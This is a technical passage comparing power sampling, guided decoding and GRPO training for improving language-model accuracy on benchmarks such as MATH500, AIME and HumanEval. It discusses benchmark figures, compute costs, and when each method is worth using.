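If the guided system can run the tests, best-of-N should use them too, instead of ranking its outputs by probability as in the HumanEval experiment described earlier.

The prompt, temperature, length limit and software should also be the same. Plain sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline for mathematics and code, where a lower temperature often helps a lot without extra compute.

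Comparisons on small benchmarks require repeated runs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 as 10.0% in a run with eight sampled answers per problem and 12.5% in another with 16. With only one answer per problem, accuracy would vary even more, and each extra solved problem would add 3.3 points. Repeated runs reduce this noise but do not make the 30 problems more representative. The comparison should therefore pair results by problem and estimate uncertainty by resampling the problems.

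### Power sampling

One useful baseline has no external reward at all. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raises the probability of each complete output to a power α above 1:

target(x) = p(x)^α / Z

Because p^α equals p · exp((α − 1) · log p), power sampling uses the exponential target with log p(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). It therefore favours outputs that already have high probability under the base model, even when they are wrong.

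Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a power, which has a different effect from raising the probability of the complete answer to that power. Suppose an answer can open with A, which leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three with probability 0.2 each. At α = 4, the power target opens with A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete answer. Sampling at the equivalent temperature of 1/4 opens with A only 16% of the time, because the choice depends on the total probability of the answers that follow each opening, which is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

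Karan and Du sample from this target with Metropolis–Hastings moves like those described earlier, but accept or reject each rewrite according to the base model's probabilities. They generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4 and try ten rewrites before starting the next block. Producing an answer of T tokens this way takes about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as plain sampling. This factor is 8.84 for their average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, and would be 88 for an answer ten times as long.

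With Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.8% to 70.6%, while the same model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO reached 74.0%. On HumanEval, power sampling scored 62.2% and the trained model 56.1%. The largest lead over training that Karan and Du report, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, mostly reflects a failed training run that lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

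### Faster power sampling

In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) replace the repeated rewriting with lookahead. For each promising next token, the base model writes M continuations. The system raises their probabilities to the power α − 1 and uses the average as the prefix's value. Dividing one estimated average by another introduces a bias proportional to 1/M. The system corrects for this by recomputing the result with each continuation left out in turn, which reduces the bias to the order of 1/M². Ji and colleagues report less than a tenth of the latency of Metropolis–Hastings.

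*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) uses SMC with 64 drafts. It samples each draft's tokens at temperature 1/α and, at every step, multiplies the draft's weight by the sum of p(token)^α over the vocabulary. At α = 4, this factor is about 0.81 when one token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.125 when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. The system therefore makes more copies of drafts with few uncertain choices. α rises gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that the system doesn't discard drafts too early.

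The following table gives the percentages that Azizi and colleagues report. Their best-of-64 selects the output with the highest probability under the base model. The times are for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Time relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 1.24 |
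| Best-of-64 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 65.9 | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 1.61 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 74.0 | 78.0 | 56.1 | – |

Lowering the temperature alone accounts for 60% of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, and for 73% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Power-SMC is fast because its 64 drafts run in parallel on a graphics processor that would otherwise be partly idle. It still generates about 64 times as much text as plain sampling, and on a busy server that capacity would otherwise serve other users. Part of its speed advantage may also come from the settings. Azizi and colleagues' compute analysis assumes Metropolis–Hastings blocks of 64 tokens instead of 192, which triples the token count from Karan and Du's formula.

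The HumanEval column shows why baselines need to be rerun. Plain Qwen2.5-7B scores 64.0% here and 32.9% in Karan and Du's paper. Metropolis–Hastings adds 12.2 points here and 29.3 in their paper, although the model and the method are the same.

### What the reward contributes

Comparing a guided system with power sampling gives a rough estimate of how much of the guided system's gain comes from the reward. The next table shows this comparison for MATH500, using percentages from *Sampling for Quality*, where a process reward model guides SMC with lookahead.

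| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8 | 49.6 | 36.2 |
| Best power-sampling method | 71.6 | 75.8 | 46.4 |
| SMC with reward and lookahead | 79.0 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| Share of the gain beyond power sampling | 25% | 8% | 58% |

The two Qwen models achieve most of the gain without any reward. The last row is only a rough estimate, because the guided system also differs in lookahead and computation, and the power-sampling figures come from earlier work. On GPQA, lowering the temperature of DeepSeek-Math-7B alone gave 43.0%, slightly more than the guided system's 42.4%.

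### Paying per answer or paying once

Korbak and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward has the same target distribution as guided decoding. With reinforcement learning, however, most of the extra computation happens before anyone uses the model. Suppose developers generate 16 answers to each of 7,500 training problems and repeat this ten times, for a total of 1.2 million answers. If learning from an answer takes three times as much computation as generating it, training takes as much computation as generating 4.8 million answers.

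A guided system that uses 128 answers' worth of computation per prompt would reach this much extra computation after about 38,000 prompts. Filtering at a pass rate of 20% takes five answers per prompt, so it would reach the same amount after 1.2 million prompts. These break-even points assume that both methods are accurate enough for the task.

Training can also make each answer longer. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-trained model averaged 6,504 tokens per answer on AIME problems, twice as many as its base model. In the filtering example, doubling the length would move the break-even point to 1.6 million prompts. Ayoub and colleagues counter this by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor slightly below 1, once for each reasoning token. With a factor of 0.9999, the reward falls to 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.74 after 3,000. They report substantially shorter answers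 at the same accuracy. They sampled more answers per problem in the discounted runs so that all methods processed a similar number of tokens in training.

Training needs a checker only for the training problems, so an answer key is enough. But a trained model gives no assurance that any particular answer is correct, whereas guided decoding with a test suite or a proof assistant can withhold answers that fail.

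Changing the reward is easiest when the decoder calls a checker directly. A developer can add a test or ban a function and have the change take effect the same day, or apply different rules for different customers. If the decoder uses a trained critic, the developer has to refit the critic, which is usually a smaller job than retraining the base model. If the model was trained with reinforcement learning, changing the reward usually requires another training run.

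### Direct comparisons with training

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on newer models and harder problems. They trained each model with GRPO on a collection of mathematics problems, after removing those that also appear in AIME 2022 or 2023. Plain sampling used a temperature of 0.6, and every method was limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

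| Benchmark and base model | Greedy | Plain sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
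| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Training scores highest in every row, and power sampling brings no consistent benefit on AIME. On MATH500, training leads power sampling by about 10 points, compared with fewer than 4 in Karan and Du's experiments with the Qwen2.5 models. A stronger training run may explain part of the larger gap. Power sampling's gain over plain sampling is also much smaller than in the earlier papers, probably in part because the plain baseline uses a lower temperature.

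The sampler had trouble with long answers. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% with plain sampling to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text tends to be highly probable under a language model, so a target that favors probable text may encourage it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two models. The base model writes the answer, but the system uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differ, which happens for about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Much of the benefit of training therefore seems to come from a small number of choices. This is encouraging for guided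 decoding in principle, but the experiment needed a trained model to find those choices.

These experiments compare training with a sampler that has no reward. *Sampling for Quality* decodes with a reward, but its trained model learned from a different one. None of these papers includes a clean comparison, which would use the same checker for training and decoding and report the total computation of each.

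### Models already trained to reason

In practice, many builders need to know how much guidance adds to a model that has already had this kind of training. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which they describe as tuned for reasoning.

| Benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| HumanEval | 46.8 | 40.8 | 50.6 |
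| GPQA | 19.2 | 25.3 | 35.4 |

The gain on MATH500 is 4.2 points, compared with more than 20 for the two Qwen2.5 models. Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes the model finish its reasoning too soon, which would explain why a low temperature hurts on two benchmarks. The large gain on GPQA is harder to interpret, because plain sampling probably lost many points when the strict answer parser could not read the output. Random guessing on the four-choice questions would score 25%. The limit of 2,048 tokens may also have cut off long reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about models that are allowed to reason at length.

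Zhang and colleagues' trained model better indicates the room for improvement. On the 120 AIME problems, 19.3% of its answers were correct, but at least one of 16 answers was correct for 40.0% of the problems. The base model's figures were 10.0% and 30.0%. An exact checker could therefore double the trained model's score by choosing among 16 answers. A critic or a vote, working without an answer key, would recover only part of this gain.

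Guidance uses many tokens when the model reasons at length. At 6,504 tokens per answer, best-of-16 takes about 104,000 tokens per problem, and the lookahead scheme with 16 drafts and eight blocks would take about 830,000. A builder should therefore start with plain samples from the trained model and add guidance only if it beats them using the same number of tokens.

Training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, which matters when many answers are sampled. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Azizi and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer levelled off near 90% after GRPO, while 16 power samples reached about 98%. On the same benchmark, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen3-4B solved 94.7% of the problems with 16 answers, compared with 82.9% for the base model. The loss of variety seems to depend on the model and the training,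 so it should be measured before choosing which model to sample from.

### Training on guided samples

Guided decoding can also produce training data. The system searches for answers that pass the checker, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. If the samples follow the target distribution, the model learns to sample from that distribution without searching. *Sampling for Quality* proposes this use as future work, and *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) applies a similar idea to the power distribution.

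Guided samples are most valuable for training on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight plain samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because it compares the answers' rewards and they are all the same. A guided search may find a correct answer to learn from. SMC often returns near-copies of one draft, so the developer should remove duplicates and limit the number of answers per problem. Reinforcement learning algorithms that expect samples from the current model also need a correction for the different sampling distribution, but plain imitation does not.

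False positives do more lasting damage in training data than in decoding. In the earlier example where 51% of accepted drafts are right, a model that imitated them perfectly would be right 51% of the time, up from 5%, and would pass the checker every time. A second round with the same checker could not improve the model, because the checker would accept everything it wrote. A decoding system can switch to a better checker at once, but a trained model has to be retrained.

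Sampling more drafts makes this worse on problems the model cannot solve. Suppose every draft for a problem is wrong and the checker accepts 5% of wrong drafts. The chance of accepting at least one is 19% with four drafts and 96% with 64, so at 64 drafts nearly every unsolvable problem would add wrong answers to the training set. Leaving out problems where passes are extremely rare reduces this risk, and the earlier advice about held-back tests and reading accepted answers also applies.

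### Choosing between them

Even where the earlier advice favours guided decoding, it is worth the extra computation only if it gives better results than plain sampling with the same total computation. Both methods are better suited than training to small numbers of prompts, rewards that change often and models whose weights the builder cannot change.

Reinforcement learning makes more sense for a stable task with many prompts, especially if users need quick replies or no checker will be available for their questions. It requires access to the model's weights and a checker strict enough for the model to learn from.

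Combining training with guided decoding is reasonable when a checker also works on new problems, as with user-supplied tests or formal proofs. Training raises the chance that each draft is right, and the checker then selects among several drafts. If training has made the drafts too similar, the builder can take some from the base model.
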